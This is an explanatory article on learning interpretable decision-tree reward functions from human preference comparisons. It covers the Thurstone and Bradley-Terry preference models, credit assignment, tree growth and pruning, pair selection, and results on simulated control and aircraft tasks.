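# Learning decision-tree reward functions from human preferences

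## What a tree-structured reward function is

A reward function gives a reinforcement-learning agent a number for each step of its behaviour, and the agent learns to maximise the total. A tree-structured reward function, or reward tree, is a reward function in the form of a decision tree, ideally one small enough for a person to read. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, AAMAS 2022) shows how to learn such a tree from people's judgements about which of two pieces of behaviour is better.

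The usual alternative is to write the reward by hand, which is difficult. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, needed reward functions for three simulated flying tasks and spent several hours getting them to produce sensible flight. Their formula for landing has fifteen terms, each with a weight chosen by hand, such as 0.05 for altitude, 0.1 for g-force and a penalty of 10 for touching the ground before the runway. They thought many other formulas would have been equally reasonable. An agent maximises whatever formula it is given, so a missing term or a badly chosen weight can cause bad behaviour.

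When a reward is learned from comparisons, people don't have to write a formula for it. But most researchers who learn rewards this way store them in neural networks, so nobody can read what the agent is working towards. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, consider an unreadable reward worse than an unreadable agent, because it also hides where the agent's behaviour came from and whether it matches what people wanted. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, add that an explanation of an agent's choices covers only what triggers each action in one setting. Knowing the reward helps predict how an agent would act with a different body or under different physics.

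### Trajectories, fitness and preference labels

An agent acts in steps. At each step, the environment is in some state, which here is a list of numbers such as positions and speeds. The agent picks an action, also a list of numbers, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions. An episode is one run from start to finish, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in that episode. Every episode lasts 200 steps in three of Bewley and Lecue's four test tasks and 300 steps in the fourth.

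They also distinguish fitness from reward. Fitness is the true quality of a whole trajectory in the eyes of the person judging it, who may be unable to write it down. The reward function is a stand-in for fitness that scores one step at a time, because a learning agent needs guidance about single decisions. The agent's real success depends both on how much reward it collects and on how well the reward tracks fitness.

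Evidence about fitness comes from preference labels. A person watches two trajectories and judges which is better. In Bewley and Lecue's survey, people answered on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer the left one) to 10 (strongly prefer the right one). The researchers converted each answer into a probability that the left trajectory is fitter, from 0.9 for an answer of 0 to 0.1 for an answer of 10, with 5 becoming 0.5. They avoided probabilities of 0 and 1 to allow for mistakes, and because certainty would produce infinite values in the formulas below.

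Bewley and colleagues use comparisons rather than marks out of ten, citing psychological experiments in which people found relative judgements easier and made them more consistently. This is partly because a marker has to remember an absolute scale, which drifts over time.

### From comparisons to numbers

To get from labels to a reward, one needs an assumption about how people produce labels. The common starting point is that each trajectory has some fitness F, and that the chance of a person preferring A to B rises with the difference F(A) − F(B). Two classic formulas turn this into a probability. The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, uses the logistic curve:

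P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(F(B) − F(A)))

Thurstone's model, from 1927, uses the bell curve. In its simplest form, called Case V, it is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ(F(A) − F(B))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With equal fitness both formulas give 0.5. With a difference of 1, Bradley-Terry gives 0.73 and Thurstone 0.84. The formulas also run backwards, which is how they are useful for learning: a label of 0.9 implies a fitness difference of about 2.2 under Bradley-Terry and about 1.3 under Thurstone.

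Bewley and Lecue say the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models often behave similarly. They chose Thurstone's because its full version divides the difference by a measure of its uncertainty, which their learning algorithm uses. Bradley-Terry is more common, and *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) still describes it as a standard assumption.

A second assumption does much more work. It is that a person values each step separately and then adds up the values, with every step counting equally:

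F(A) = r(step 1) + r(step 2) + … + r(step T)

Because a trajectory's total reward is the sum of its step rewards, a judgement about the whole trajectory can be turned into a reward for single steps, which any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can then maximise. It also means that comparisons give information only about differences between rewards. If every episode has 200 steps, adding 5 to the reward of every step raises every total by 1,000 and changes no comparison. This depends on the episodes having equal length. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a task with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. If that reward is raised to +1, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever, yet the predicted preferences between clips of equal length do not change.

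### Do people really add up the steps?

People probably don't judge a clip by adding up the rewards of its steps, at least not faithfully, and Bewley and Lecue say so in an appendix. *PREFAB* (2026) summarises the peak-end rule, a finding from psychology that people judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its end, and much less by its average. Someone who has just watched a video of an agent may do the same. People may also judge what nearly happened. A car that almost hits a wall may look bad even if every step of the drive was fine, and a promising final position may earn credit for a success that would come after the clip ends.

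Bewley and Lecue tried to reduce the first problem by showing the two videos side by side on an endless loop, with no time limit. They had no remedy for the second. They justify summing by its "simplicity and mathematical convenience", and call a more realistic account of human judgement an important direction for future work.

Knox and colleagues test the assumption that people prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards, using the example of two short clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading for the wall but has not hit it yet. In the second, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher sum because the scrape lowers the second clip's total, while the coming crash falls outside the first clip. Most people would presumably still prefer the second. The researchers propose instead that people respond to regret, meaning how far the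 behaviour falls short of the best available decisions.

They then collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people about a simulated delivery van and measured how well each model predicted them. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69, where lower is better. The summed-reward model did better than guessing, with a loss of 0.62, and the regret model did better still, with 0.57.

It is less clear how much of this applies to reward trees. Bewley and Lecue compare whole episodes, so a clip cannot end just before a crash. If the environment is also deterministic, the regret formula differs from the summed one only in adjusting for the starting position. A person following the regret formula would forgive a low total when the agent started somewhere bad. That difference remains in these experiments because several of the tasks start from random positions, but it is a narrower problem than the one with the car.

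In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained people to judge by summed reward, as the preference model assumes. Their labels then fit the model better, even when they went on to judge a different game, but the rewards learned from those labels were no better. Other researchers have changed the model instead. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) draws on the peak-end rule and tests the idea that perceived value rises to a peak and then falls until the person steps in. *SP3O* (2026) uses a model between summed reward and regret, and notes that most work in the field still assumes summed reward.

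### The tree

Write each step as one list of numbers, the state variables followed by the action variables. A reward tree is a set of yes-or-no tests on that list. Every test has the same form: is variable number d at least c? A "yes" leads down one branch and a "no" down the other, to another test or to an end point, called a leaf. Each leaf holds one fixed reward. (It also holds a variance, an estimate of how uncertain that reward is.)

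Because each test looks at a single variable, each leaf covers a box whose sides run parallel to the axes. The boxes do not overlap, and together they cover every possible combination of state and action. To score a trajectory, count the steps that fall in each box, multiply each count by that leaf's reward, and add:

total = n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + … + nₘrₘ

where m is the number of leaves.

Bewley and Lecue's small maze task, FoodLava, is a good worked example. The agent moves a dot around a square with two walls inside it, where the horizontal position x and vertical position y each run from 0 to 10. The true reward is +1 for each step in the "food" corner, where x and y are both at least 8. It is −1 for each step in the "lava", where x is at most 3, and 0 everywhere else.

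Three tests are enough to write this as a tree. The first is whether x is at least 3. If not, the agent is in the lava. If so, the second test is whether x is at least 8. If not, the agent is on neutral ground. If so, the third test is whether y is at least 8, which separates the food from the strip of neutral ground below it. (The tree misclassifies points exactly on the line x = 3, but this makes no practical difference.) The neutral ground needs two leaves because it is L-shaped and each leaf has to be a box.

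Now take a 200-step trajectory with 20 steps in the lava, 60 on neutral ground and 120 at the food:

| Leaf | Region | Reward per step | Steps | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x below 3 (lava) | −1 | 20 | −20 |
| 2 | x from 3 up to 8 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| 3 | x at least 8, y below 8 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 4 | x and y both at least 8 (food) | +1 | 120 | +120 |
| | **Total** | | **200** | **100** |

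The order of the steps does not affect the total reward. Twenty steps in lava carry the same penalty at the start as at the end, so this kind of tree cannot represent the peak-end rule.

The tree's ranking can conflict with a person's preferences. Suppose a second trajectory never touches the lava and spends 150 steps on neutral ground and 50 at the food. Its total reward is 50, so the tree ranks it below the first. A person who thinks touching lava is unforgivable would rank it above the first. A harsher lava reward, say −10, would reproduce that person's choice, but it would also make twenty steps in lava twenty times as bad as one, when the person may only care whether the trajectory touched lava at all.

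The learning algorithm has to find these boundaries from the labels. In one run with simulated labels, it put the edges of the food region at x = 7.95 and y = 8.06.

### Between linear and neural rewards

Before neural networks became the usual choice, researchers often learned linear rewards, which multiply each variable by a weight and add up the results. Linear rewards are very easy to read and are still used. For example, *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* assumes a linear reward so that its method of choosing questions works. But a linear reward in x and y cannot describe FoodLava. If the reward increases with x, it rises a little with every movement to the right, even across neutral ground where the true reward is flat. Someone could add a variable for "is in the food corner", but that would mean writing the reward by hand again.

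A neural network could fit the maze easily, but it would be hard to read. The neural reward model that Bewley and colleagues used for comparison in their aircraft work has three layers of 256 units, so it has at least tens of thousands of weights, none of which means much alone. A tree with 20 leaves has 19 tests and 20 rewards, and would fit on a page. Bewley and colleagues describe trees as a "third way" between the two.

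Researchers try to explain neural rewards after training by measuring which inputs matter most, probing the network with altered situations, or transforming the reward into a simpler equivalent. The literature calls these explanations post hoc, and calls a model intrinsically interpretable if people can read it directly. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) makes the same distinction. *DT-PBO* (2025), which argues for trees in a neighbouring field, points out that a post hoc method approximates the learned function, so it cannot guarantee a faithful account. With a reward tree, anyone checking an agent can read the exact rule that trains it. That rule may still be bad, for instance if it rewards something that merely accompanies good behaviour in the data.

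Bewley's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents*, also uses trees to describe policies and how an environment changes. A reward tree describes only the reward, though, and the agents that Bewley and Lecue trained still chose their actions with neural networks.

A reward tree is readable only if its variables mean something to the reader and there are not too many of them. In RoboCar, a driving task from the 2022 paper, the state includes the distance to the goal, so a tree can express "close to the goal" with one test. If the state included only the coordinates of the car and the goal, the tree would need many boxes to express the same idea. Kalra and Brown point out that box-shaped regions often work with a few variables but do not scale to many, let alone to the raw pixels of an image.

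Smooth rewards are also awkward for a tree to represent. In Pendulum, another of the four tasks, the agent has to swing a pole upright and hold it there, and the main part of the true reward is a penalty equal to the square of the pole's angle from upright, in radians. Imagine a tree that tests this angle directly and divides the range from upright to hanging straight down into four equal leaves. Its best approximation is the average penalty in each leaf, about 0.2, 1.4, 3.9 and 7.6, whereas the true penalty rises smoothly from 0 to 9.9. The penalty is 7.6 throughout the lowest leaf, so lifting the pole from 180 degrees to 140 doesn't improve the reward, which changes only when the pole passes 135. Even with this one variable, doubling the number of leaves would only roughly halve the error, and the tree would take twice as long to read. The same weakness may explain why, in the aircraft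 experiments, the trees trailed the neural networks most on the task whose true reward was a linear formula.

Kalra and Brown tried a softer kind of tree, in which each step belongs partly to every leaf and receives a weighted average of the leaves' rewards. This smooths out the jumps in reward, but a reward can no longer be traced to a single leaf. Using only the most likely leaf makes the reward traceable again but brings back the jumps. Kalra and Brown describe a tension between finely graded rewards that help an agent learn and simple rewards that a person can follow.

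## How the tree is learned from comparisons

A neural reward model learns from preference labels by gradient descent. A program measures the model's error in predicting the labels, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect that error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. The same procedure could adjust the rewards in a tree's leaves, but not the thresholds in its tests.

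Suppose a test asks whether the distance to the goal is at least 2, and the closest distances in the data on either side are 1.93 and 2.04. Moving the threshold anywhere between those values sends every step to the same leaf as before, so the error doesn't change. Once the threshold passes 2.04, a step switches leaves and the error jumps. Because the error is flat almost everywhere, its slope can't be used to find a better threshold. Choosing which variable to test is even harder, because there is nothing halfway between testing distance and testing speed.

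Trying every possible tree isn't practical. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, notes that finding the best tree is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Bewley and Lecue therefore solve four easier problems in turn: they score whole trajectories, turn the scores into leaf rewards, grow the tree, and prune it. They grow the tree greedily, which means adding one test at a time and always choosing the one that helps most at that moment. Greedy growth can miss better trees. In Marton's example, a dataset of heart-attack patients, the best-looking first split led a standard greedy method to a much less accurate tree than a non-greedy method found.

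Some trees can be trained with gradients. Kalra and Brown do this with their soft trees, whose error changes smoothly. Bewley and colleagues decided against other gradient-trained trees because each test combined several variables and would be hard to read. Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2023) then showed in *GradTree* how to train ordinary trees with one variable per test. Their program uses hard yes-or-no tests to make predictions but treats the tests as smooth when it computes the gradient. They tested it on classification, and Marton later used it for policies.

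### Scoring whole trajectories

The first stage ignores the tree and gives each trajectory i a single fitness estimate, μᵢ. Each label implies a fitness difference, which for a label of 0.9 is Φ⁻¹(0.9), or about 1.28, where Φ⁻¹ is Thurstone's formula run backwards. The estimates are the numbers that come closest to all the implied differences at once. If yᵢⱼ is the label for trajectories i and j, they minimise

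sum over labelled pairs of [Φ⁻¹(yᵢⱼ) − (μᵢ − μⱼ)]²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with a direct solution:

μ = (AᵀA)⁻¹ Aᵀ Φ⁻¹(y)

The matrix A has one row per label, with 1 in the column of one trajectory, −1 in the column of the other and 0 elsewhere. Comparisons determine only the differences between estimates, so infinitely many solutions fit equally well and the inverse in this formula doesn't exist. Any of these solutions will do, such as one whose estimates average zero.

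Suppose a person watches three trajectories of ten steps each and prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each time with a label of 0.9. Each label implies a gap of 1.28, but the first two gaps together put A 2.56 above C. The least-squares fit gives 0.854 to A, 0 to B and −0.854 to C, which makes the first two gaps 0.43 too small and the third 0.43 too large. Such conflicts are common in Bewley and Lecue's experiments with simulated labels, because their oracle, a program that labels pairs according to a known reward function, gives 0.9 to every winner regardless of the margin.

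### Equal credit for every step

The fitness estimates don't identify which steps made A good. Bewley and Lecue give every step an equal share, so each of A's ten steps gets 0.0854. The reward of a leaf is the average share of all the steps that fall in it. If trajectory i has T steps and spends nₓᵢ of them in leaf x, then

rₓ = Σᵢ nₓᵢ (μᵢ / T) / Σᵢ nₓᵢ

Suppose the tree has one test, which separates steps near the goal from steps far from it. A spends 8 steps near the goal, B spends 5 and C spends 1. The two leaf rewards are

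near: (8 × 0.0854 + 5 × 0 − 1 × 0.0854) / 14 = 0.043

far: (2 × 0.0854 + 5 × 0 − 9 × 0.0854) / 16 = −0.037

The tree then scores the three trajectories as follows:

| Trajectory | Fitness estimate | Share per step | Steps near | Steps far | Total reward from the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.854 | 0.085 | 8 | 2 | 0.267 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.027 |
| C | −0.854 | −0.085 | 1 | 9 | −0.294 |

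The order is right, but the gaps have shrunk from 0.854 to 0.240 between A and B, and to 0.320 between B and C. This happens because A's two steps far from the goal get as much credit as its eight steps near it, which brings the two leaf rewards closer together.

Bewley and Lecue describe equal credit as the weakest assumption available, since nobody knows in advance which steps mattered. However, it can reward things that merely happen alongside good behaviour. The preference labels alone don't determine how to divide the credit. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) show that many different divisions among steps give the same totals and therefore predict the same preferences. They avoid this problem by training the policy on whole segments of behaviour instead of scoring single steps.

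Another solution is to add information from expert demonstrations. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to steps that resemble an expert's. With one demonstration and 100 labels, a robot trained this way closed a box in 47% of attempts, compared with 2% with a standard neural reward. On a lever-pulling task, where the robot already succeeded 98% of the time with the standard reward, the weights made no real difference. Gao and colleagues also found that the standard neural reward was almost flat within a segment, so neural rewards can also spread credit too evenly, as trees do.

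### Growing the tree

So far the near-far test was simply given. To find such tests, the algorithm measures how mixed the steps in each leaf are, using the residual sum of squares:

RSSₓ = Σᵢ nₓᵢ (μᵢ / T − rₓ)²

This is small when the steps in a leaf all come from trajectories of similar fitness. With a single leaf, the three example trajectories give a total of 0.146. After the split, the near leaf has 0.040 and the far leaf 0.058, so the total falls to 0.098.

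To choose each split, the algorithm tries every leaf, every variable and every value of that variable in the labelled trajectories, and picks the one that reduces the total most. It continues until the tree has 100 leaves. Standard software for regression trees uses the same rule, so Bewley and Lecue could use a fast existing program almost unchanged. This works only because each leaf's reward depends on the steps in that leaf alone, so splitting one leaf doesn't change the rewards of the others.

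### Pruning it back

A tree with 100 leaves is hard to read and probably fits noise in the data. The algorithm therefore undoes the splits one at a time, most recent first, until one leaf remains. It scores the tree at every size and keeps the tree with the best score.

This is where the labels come back in. For a pair of trajectories i and j, let dₓ be the difference in the number of steps they spend in leaf x. The leaf's variance, vₓ, is RSSₓ divided by the number of steps in the leaf. The tree's predicted difference for the pair is

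pᵢⱼ = Σₓ rₓdₓ / √(Σₓ vₓdₓ²)

and the score to minimise is

sum over labelled pairs of [Φ⁻¹(yᵢⱼ) − pᵢⱼ]² + 0.01m

where m is the number of leaves. The first part is the labelling loss, and the second is the penalty for size.

In the example, A spends three more steps near the goal than B and three fewer far from it. The difference in reward is 0.240 and the square root is 0.242, so the prediction is 0.99, compared with the 1.28 that the label implies. As a probability, that is 0.84 instead of 0.9, so dividing by the uncertainty offsets most of the shrinkage from equal credit. The prediction for the other two pairs is also 0.99. A one-leaf tree gives all three trajectories the same total, so it predicts no difference. Its squared error is 1.64 per label, against 0.08 with two leaves, and this reduction is much larger than the split's penalty of 0.01.

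Bewley and Lecue found that the final tree was sometimes quite sensitive to the size of this penalty. They still used 0.01 for every task, both for simplicity and to avoid choosing a value for each task that made the results look better.

### Choosing which pairs to show

A hundred trajectories make 4,950 pairs, and Bewley and Lecue allowed about 600 labels, or roughly an hour of a person's time. They choose pairs using an optimistic estimate of each trajectory's fitness, which is the tree's total plus two standard deviations:

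uᵢ = Σₓ rₓnₓᵢ + 2√(Σₓ vₓnₓᵢ²)

In the example, this gives 1.16 for A, 0.83 for B and 0.79 for C. C's total is far below B's but more uncertain, so C's value is almost as high as B's.

The chance of picking a pair rises with the sum of the optimistic fitness estimates for its two trajectories. This favours trajectories whose fitness is uncertain, where a new label should be most informative. It also favours trajectories that the tree may be overrating, so a person can correct those estimates. Finally, it uses more labels to distinguish good behaviour from very good behaviour, so the agent still has an incentive to improve once it is mediocre.

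The algorithm never repeats a pair, and after the first comparison, every new pair must include a trajectory from an earlier comparison. Without this second rule, the trajectories could split into two groups with no comparisons between them, and the labels would not determine the fitness of one group relative to the other.

This scheme needs regular updates to the tree while labels are coming in. With simulated labels and fixed trajectories, Bewley and Lecue updated the tree every 60 labels. In their online survey, 62 people answered at different times over a week, which would have made regular updates technically complicated. Bewley and Lecue therefore fitted the tree once at the end, so the survey pairs were essentially random. They think regular updates would probably have given better results.

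When the trajectories come from an agent that is still learning, timing matters too. If labels arrive at a constant rate, early trajectories get more than their share, because there are few others to compare them with. Bewley and Lecue collect labels in batches that grow over time, and each pair in a batch must include at least one new trajectory. With K labels in total, N trajectories in total and a batch after every f new trajectories, the size of batch b is

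K × [f²(2b − 1) − f] / [N(N − 1)]

rounded to a whole number. For 600 labels, 100 trajectories and a batch every 10, the batches have 5, 18, 30, 42, 54, 66, 78, 90, 102 and 115 labels. The first batch has 45 possible pairs and the last has 945, so in both cases about one pair in eight or nine gets a label. After each batch, the algorithm refits the tree and the agent carries on training with the new rewards.

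### What the researchers tried first

Bewley and Lecue settled on this method after several others had disappointed them, and an appendix explains why.

The fitness estimates first came from the Bradley-Terry model, fitted with two algorithms. Both gave most trajectories a fitness near zero and a few a fitness several orders of magnitude larger, and those few then dominated the leaf rewards. One mistaken label could also reorder the whole ranking. The uneven spread may have been partly due to scale, because algorithms of this kind normally return a strength, which is e raised to the power of the fitness, so a fitness lead of 7 becomes a factor of about 1,100. Least squares under Thurstone's model gave a much more even spread.

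For the leaf rewards, Bewley and Lecue tried a second least-squares fit, which finds the rewards whose totals best match the fitness estimates. In the three-trajectory example, this works better than equal credit. It gives rewards of 0.129 and −0.113 and totals of 0.81, 0.08 and −0.89, close to the estimates. But the method is unreliable when few trajectories visit a leaf. Suppose one of A's eight steps near the goal falls in a leaf of its own. Least squares gives that step a reward of 0.32, three times the reward for being near the goal, because no other step in the data constrains it. Equal credit can never give a leaf more than the share of the best trajectory in it, here 0.085. Bewley and Lecue saw similarly extreme rewards in leaves that only very good or very bad trajectories had visited. The fit was also slow, since changing one leaf changes the rewards of all the others, and the program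 had to solve the whole problem again for every threshold it considered.

They also tried TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to rate video game players from the results of team matches. Each trajectory was treated as a team and each leaf as a player, whose playing time was the fraction of the episode that the trajectory spent in that leaf. This gave robust and plausible rewards as long as the tree stayed fixed. However, splitting a leaf changes the number of players, so the ratings have to be recalculated from scratch, which took seconds for each threshold. A hundred trajectories of 200 steps can have 20,000 different values of a single variable. Testing all of them for one split would take more than five hours, even at one second each.

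### The revised algorithm

Bewley and colleagues revised the method in 2022 and 2023 for their work on simulated aircraft. They kept the four stages and equal credit but changed most of the rest.

Bewley and colleagues returned to the Bradley-Terry model to estimate fitness but fitted it by gradient descent, which works here because the estimates are ordinary numbers with no thresholds. The main gain was convenience, because the new method needs only the winner of each pair. The least-squares method has to keep labels away from 0 and 1, which they considered an awkward step that biased the probabilities. The estimates changed little, which suggests that the earlier trouble came more from the fitting algorithms than from the model.

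If one trajectory wins all its comparisons, its fitness has no best value, because raising it always improves the fit. The program therefore stops when the improvement becomes tiny, then rescales the estimates to a standard spread. It also shifts them so that all the rewards have the same sign, because people find it awkward to weigh a smaller bonus against a bigger penalty. In the landing task, where an episode can end early, the rewards are all negative so that the agent has no reason to prolong its approach.

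The rule for choosing splits changed more. The old rule reduced the residual sum of squares, which measures how mixed a leaf is and is only loosely related to whether the tree predicts people's preferences. The new rule chooses the split that most reduces the number of preferences the tree gets wrong. In the three-trajectory example, a one-leaf tree gets all three preferences wrong, since a tie counts as an error, and the near-far split gets all three right. The tree then stops growing at two leaves, whereas the old rule would keep splitting as long as it could make the leaves less mixed. The new rule produced better agents on all three aircraft tasks. Bewley and colleagues also tried choosing splits by how probable they made the labels, but this was much slower and overfitted more.

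Pruning now uses the same count of errors, plus a penalty for each leaf. At each step, the program drops the test whose removal does the least harm, rather than the one added most recently. It can therefore remove an early test that later ones have made unnecessary.

The original algorithm grew each new tree from the previous one. Bewley and colleagues found that this locked in poor early splits, so they also changed the algorithm to regrow the tree from a single leaf at every update. The tests in the tree still tend to change less over time, because each new batch is a smaller part of the data. Kalra and Brown consider the regrowing a drawback because it prevents gradient descent from training the whole model at once.

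The last change simplified the algorithm by dropping the optimistic estimates and the growing batches. The revised version compares each new trajectory with a few random earlier ones. Bewley and colleagues say this works satisfactorily and that choosing pairs wasn't their focus. However, this method brings back the bias towards early trajectories. With 1,000 labels and 200 trajectories, each new trajectory gets about five comparisons when it arrives, but the first one gets about 23 on average by the end.

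The revised version still grows the tree greedily. Growth stops as soon as no single split reduces the number of errors, even if two splits together would. In his thesis, Bewley lists more scalable and more nearly optimal ways of learning trees as future work.

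## How well the trees work and what they cost in accuracy

In 2022 Bewley and Lecue tested their method on four small simulated tasks. They knew each task's true reward, so they could use it to score the behaviour of an agent trained on a learned tree.

| Task | What the agent has to do | State variables | Action variables | Training episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Swing a pole upright and hold it there | 3 | 1 | 200 |
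| LunarLander | Land a craft gently on a pad | 8 | 2 | 200 |
| FoodLava | Get out of the lava and reach the food | 2 | 2 | 400 |
| RoboCar | Drive around four obstacles to a goal that moves each episode | 9 | 2 | 1,000 |

Each task had a budget of 600 labels, or 620 in the survey. The labels came either from an oracle or from people, and the trajectories were either fixed in advance (offline) or came from the agent as it trained (online), which gives four settings. Bewley and Lecue trained five agents per task in every setting except the online test with a human, which took too much labour to repeat five times.

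The five repeats are stronger evidence in the online setting, where each agent's run produced its own tree. Offline, all five agents trained on the same tree, so their agreement shows only that training on that tree is stable.

### Fixed trajectories

For the offline tests, Bewley and Lecue first trained a "pilot" agent on the true reward and kept every trajectory from its training, from the poor early ones to the good late ones. They admit this is somewhat contrived, since anyone who has the true reward doesn't need to learn one. They also used the pilot's final performance as the benchmark.

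With oracle labels, the new agents matched the pilot on Pendulum and RoboCar and did slightly worse on LunarLander and FoodLava. Most of LunarLander's true reward depends on how much the craft's situation has improved since the previous step. A tree that sees one step at a time can't express that exactly, so the result there is better than one might expect. In FoodLava, the tree had nine leaves, although four are enough. Its high-reward box reached too far down, so some agents stopped just below the food.

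Bewley and Lecue then replaced the oracle with 62 people, recruited from computer science and engineering groups and their own contacts. Each person compared ten pairs per task. On Pendulum and LunarLander, agents trained with these human labels did only slightly worse than those trained with oracle labels. On FoodLava and RoboCar, the method failed. The FoodLava agents got through most of the maze but had no incentive to go on to the food, and the cars sometimes reached the goal and sometimes made no move towards it. Bewley and Lecue attribute these failures to causal confusion, meaning that the trees rewarded things that occurred alongside success in the data but didn't cause it.

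Their summary describes the rewards learned from people as "similarly well-aligned" to the true ones, but for the survey, that holds on two of the four tasks.

It's hard to tell how much of the failure was due to the participants. The same trajectories had worked with oracle labels, so they can't be the whole explanation, but only the oracle runs used the tree to pick informative pairs. The participants ranked the four tasks by difficulty, and the method worked on the two they found easiest. This would fit with worse labels on the harder tasks, although a random ranking would put those two first one time in six. On Pendulum, at least, people's ratings generally agreed with the true reward whatever their expertise, and agreed somewhat more when they expressed a stronger preference.

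### Trajectories from the agent itself

In the online tests, the agent trained on the current tree while new labels kept changing it. After a set number of episodes, Bewley and Lecue fixed the tree and let the agent continue training. With oracle labels, they fixed it after 200 episodes in RoboCar and 100 in the other tasks. The agents did about as well as in the offline oracle tests, doing slightly better on Pendulum and FoodLava and slightly worse on LunarLander and RoboCar. The trees typically grew quickly at first, then shrank somewhat and settled.

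The online test with human labels had a single participant, who was one of the paper's two authors. It covered only FoodLava and LunarLander.

In the first run on each task, Bewley and Lecue again fixed the tree after 100 episodes. The agents soon earned high learned reward, but their true performance gradually fell once the tree stopped changing. The trees were roughly right, but their high-reward regions were too broad. In FoodLava, the box with the highest reward covered the food and some of the ground around it, so the agent sometimes stopped short. In LunarLander, the tree gave a high reward for being close to the ground at any vertical speed, so the agent came down fast and crashed.

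A person watching would have rated these trajectories poorly, but the labels had already run out. Bewley and Lecue reran both tasks with the same number of labels, 600, spread over more of the training (300 episodes in FoodLava and 190 in LunarLander). Their batch formula put only 67 of the FoodLava labels and 167 of the LunarLander labels in the first 100 episodes, so the participant could use the rest to correct faults that appeared later.

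This fixed both problems. In FoodLava, the highest reward now covered a smaller area entirely within the food region. In LunarLander, the tree rewarded slow vertical movement and penalised falling faster than 0.55, in the simulator's units, so the agent slowed as it approached the ground. On both tasks the agent almost matched the pilot, and Bewley and Lecue saw no later decline.

For LunarLander, though, the absence of a decline in the second run is weak evidence, because only ten episodes were left after the tree was final. The first run had 100 left, and its decline was gradual. FoodLava had 100 left in the second run and 300 in the first. There was only one run of each kind, and the participant had already seen what went wrong in the first. Bewley and Lecue say their participants had no direct knowledge of the true rewards, but this can hardly apply to an author who took part, since the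 authors designed FoodLava.

Fixing the tree early doesn't always hurt performance. The oracle runs on FoodLava also stopped at 100 episodes and did slightly better than the offline runs. Perhaps an oracle that never makes a mistake can draw a tight boundary around the food from early trajectories, while a person needs to see the agent exploit a loose one.

### The price of a readable reward

These results don't show how much accuracy is lost by using a readable tree instead of a neural network, because Bewley and Lecue didn't train any neural reward models for comparison. When an agent using a learned tree does slightly worse than the pilot, the cause could be the tree or having only 600 labels. A neural model trained on the same labels might have done better or worse.

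The comparison comes from the aircraft study, which Bewley and colleagues released in 2022 and published in 2023. The study has three tasks, and in each the agent flies one aircraft relative to a second:

- In Follow, the agent turns around and joins an aircraft flying in a straight line.
- In Chase, it pursues an aircraft that manoeuvres at random, without dropping below an altitude of 50.
- In Land, it approaches a runway, and the second "aircraft" just marks the ideal landing position.

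An episode lasts 20 steps of about a second each, or up to 25 in Land. The true rewards for the first two tasks are

Follow: −(distance + 0.05 × closing speed + 10 × tilt error)

Chase: −(|distance − 20| + 10 × line-of-sight error + 5 × roll + 100 if altitude is below 50)

Tilt error is the angle between the two aircraft's upward directions, and closing speed is negative when the distance is shrinking. Land uses the fifteen-term formula.

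The reward models took 30 features of each step as input, such as distance, altitude and g-force, instead of the 78 numbers in its raw description. Bewley and colleagues chose the features with the help of aerospace engineers. The features contain all the information that determines the true rewards, so a model only has to learn which ones matter and how. This helps the trees in particular, just as having the distance to the goal as a variable does in RoboCar.

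Each run used 1,000 oracle preferences over 200 trajectories, and each combination of task and model had ten runs. The neural and tree versions differed only in the reward model and how it learned. Both used an agent that plans ten steps ahead with a learned model of how the aircraft moves. Bewley and colleagues also tried the kind of agent from the earlier paper on Follow, and it needed about 50,000 episodes to match the planning agent's performance after 200. That took nine hours instead of an hour or less, and a human labeller would have spent most of that time waiting.

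To compare models across tasks, Bewley and colleagues use the oracle regret ratio:

(score with true reward − score with learned reward) / (score with true reward − score of random actions)

Each agent's score is its average total under the true reward. Suppose an agent trained on the true reward scores −100, one that acts at random scores −600, and one trained on a learned reward scores −160. The learned-reward agent falls 60 points short of the true-reward agent, and the random agent falls 500 short, so the ratio is 60 / 500, or 0.12. A ratio of 0 means the learned-reward agent does as well as the true-reward agent, and 1 means it does no better than random.

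The medians over ten runs were as follows. The last column uses the original rule for choosing splits inside the otherwise revised algorithm.

| Task | Neural model | Revised tree | Original tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | .000 | .120 | .284 |
| Chase | −.030 | .040 | .126 |
| Land | .014 | .050 | .062 |

A revised tree does worse than a neural model by 0.120 on Follow, 0.070 on Chase and 0.036 on Land. On Follow, even the best of the ten revised trees (0.057) did worse than the typical neural model. On Land, the best one (0.011) did about as well. The new splitting rule made a big difference on Follow and Chase but very little on Land.

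The agents' flight paths suggest that the trees' lower accuracy does little harm in practice. Bewley and colleagues plotted 500 trajectories for the best run of each model. On Follow, the revised tree's paths were almost indistinguishable from the neural model's, despite the difference in scores. On Chase, the agent dropped below the safe altitude in only 8 of the 500. The original splitting rule led to more visible faults, such as agents on Follow that never reached the other aircraft.

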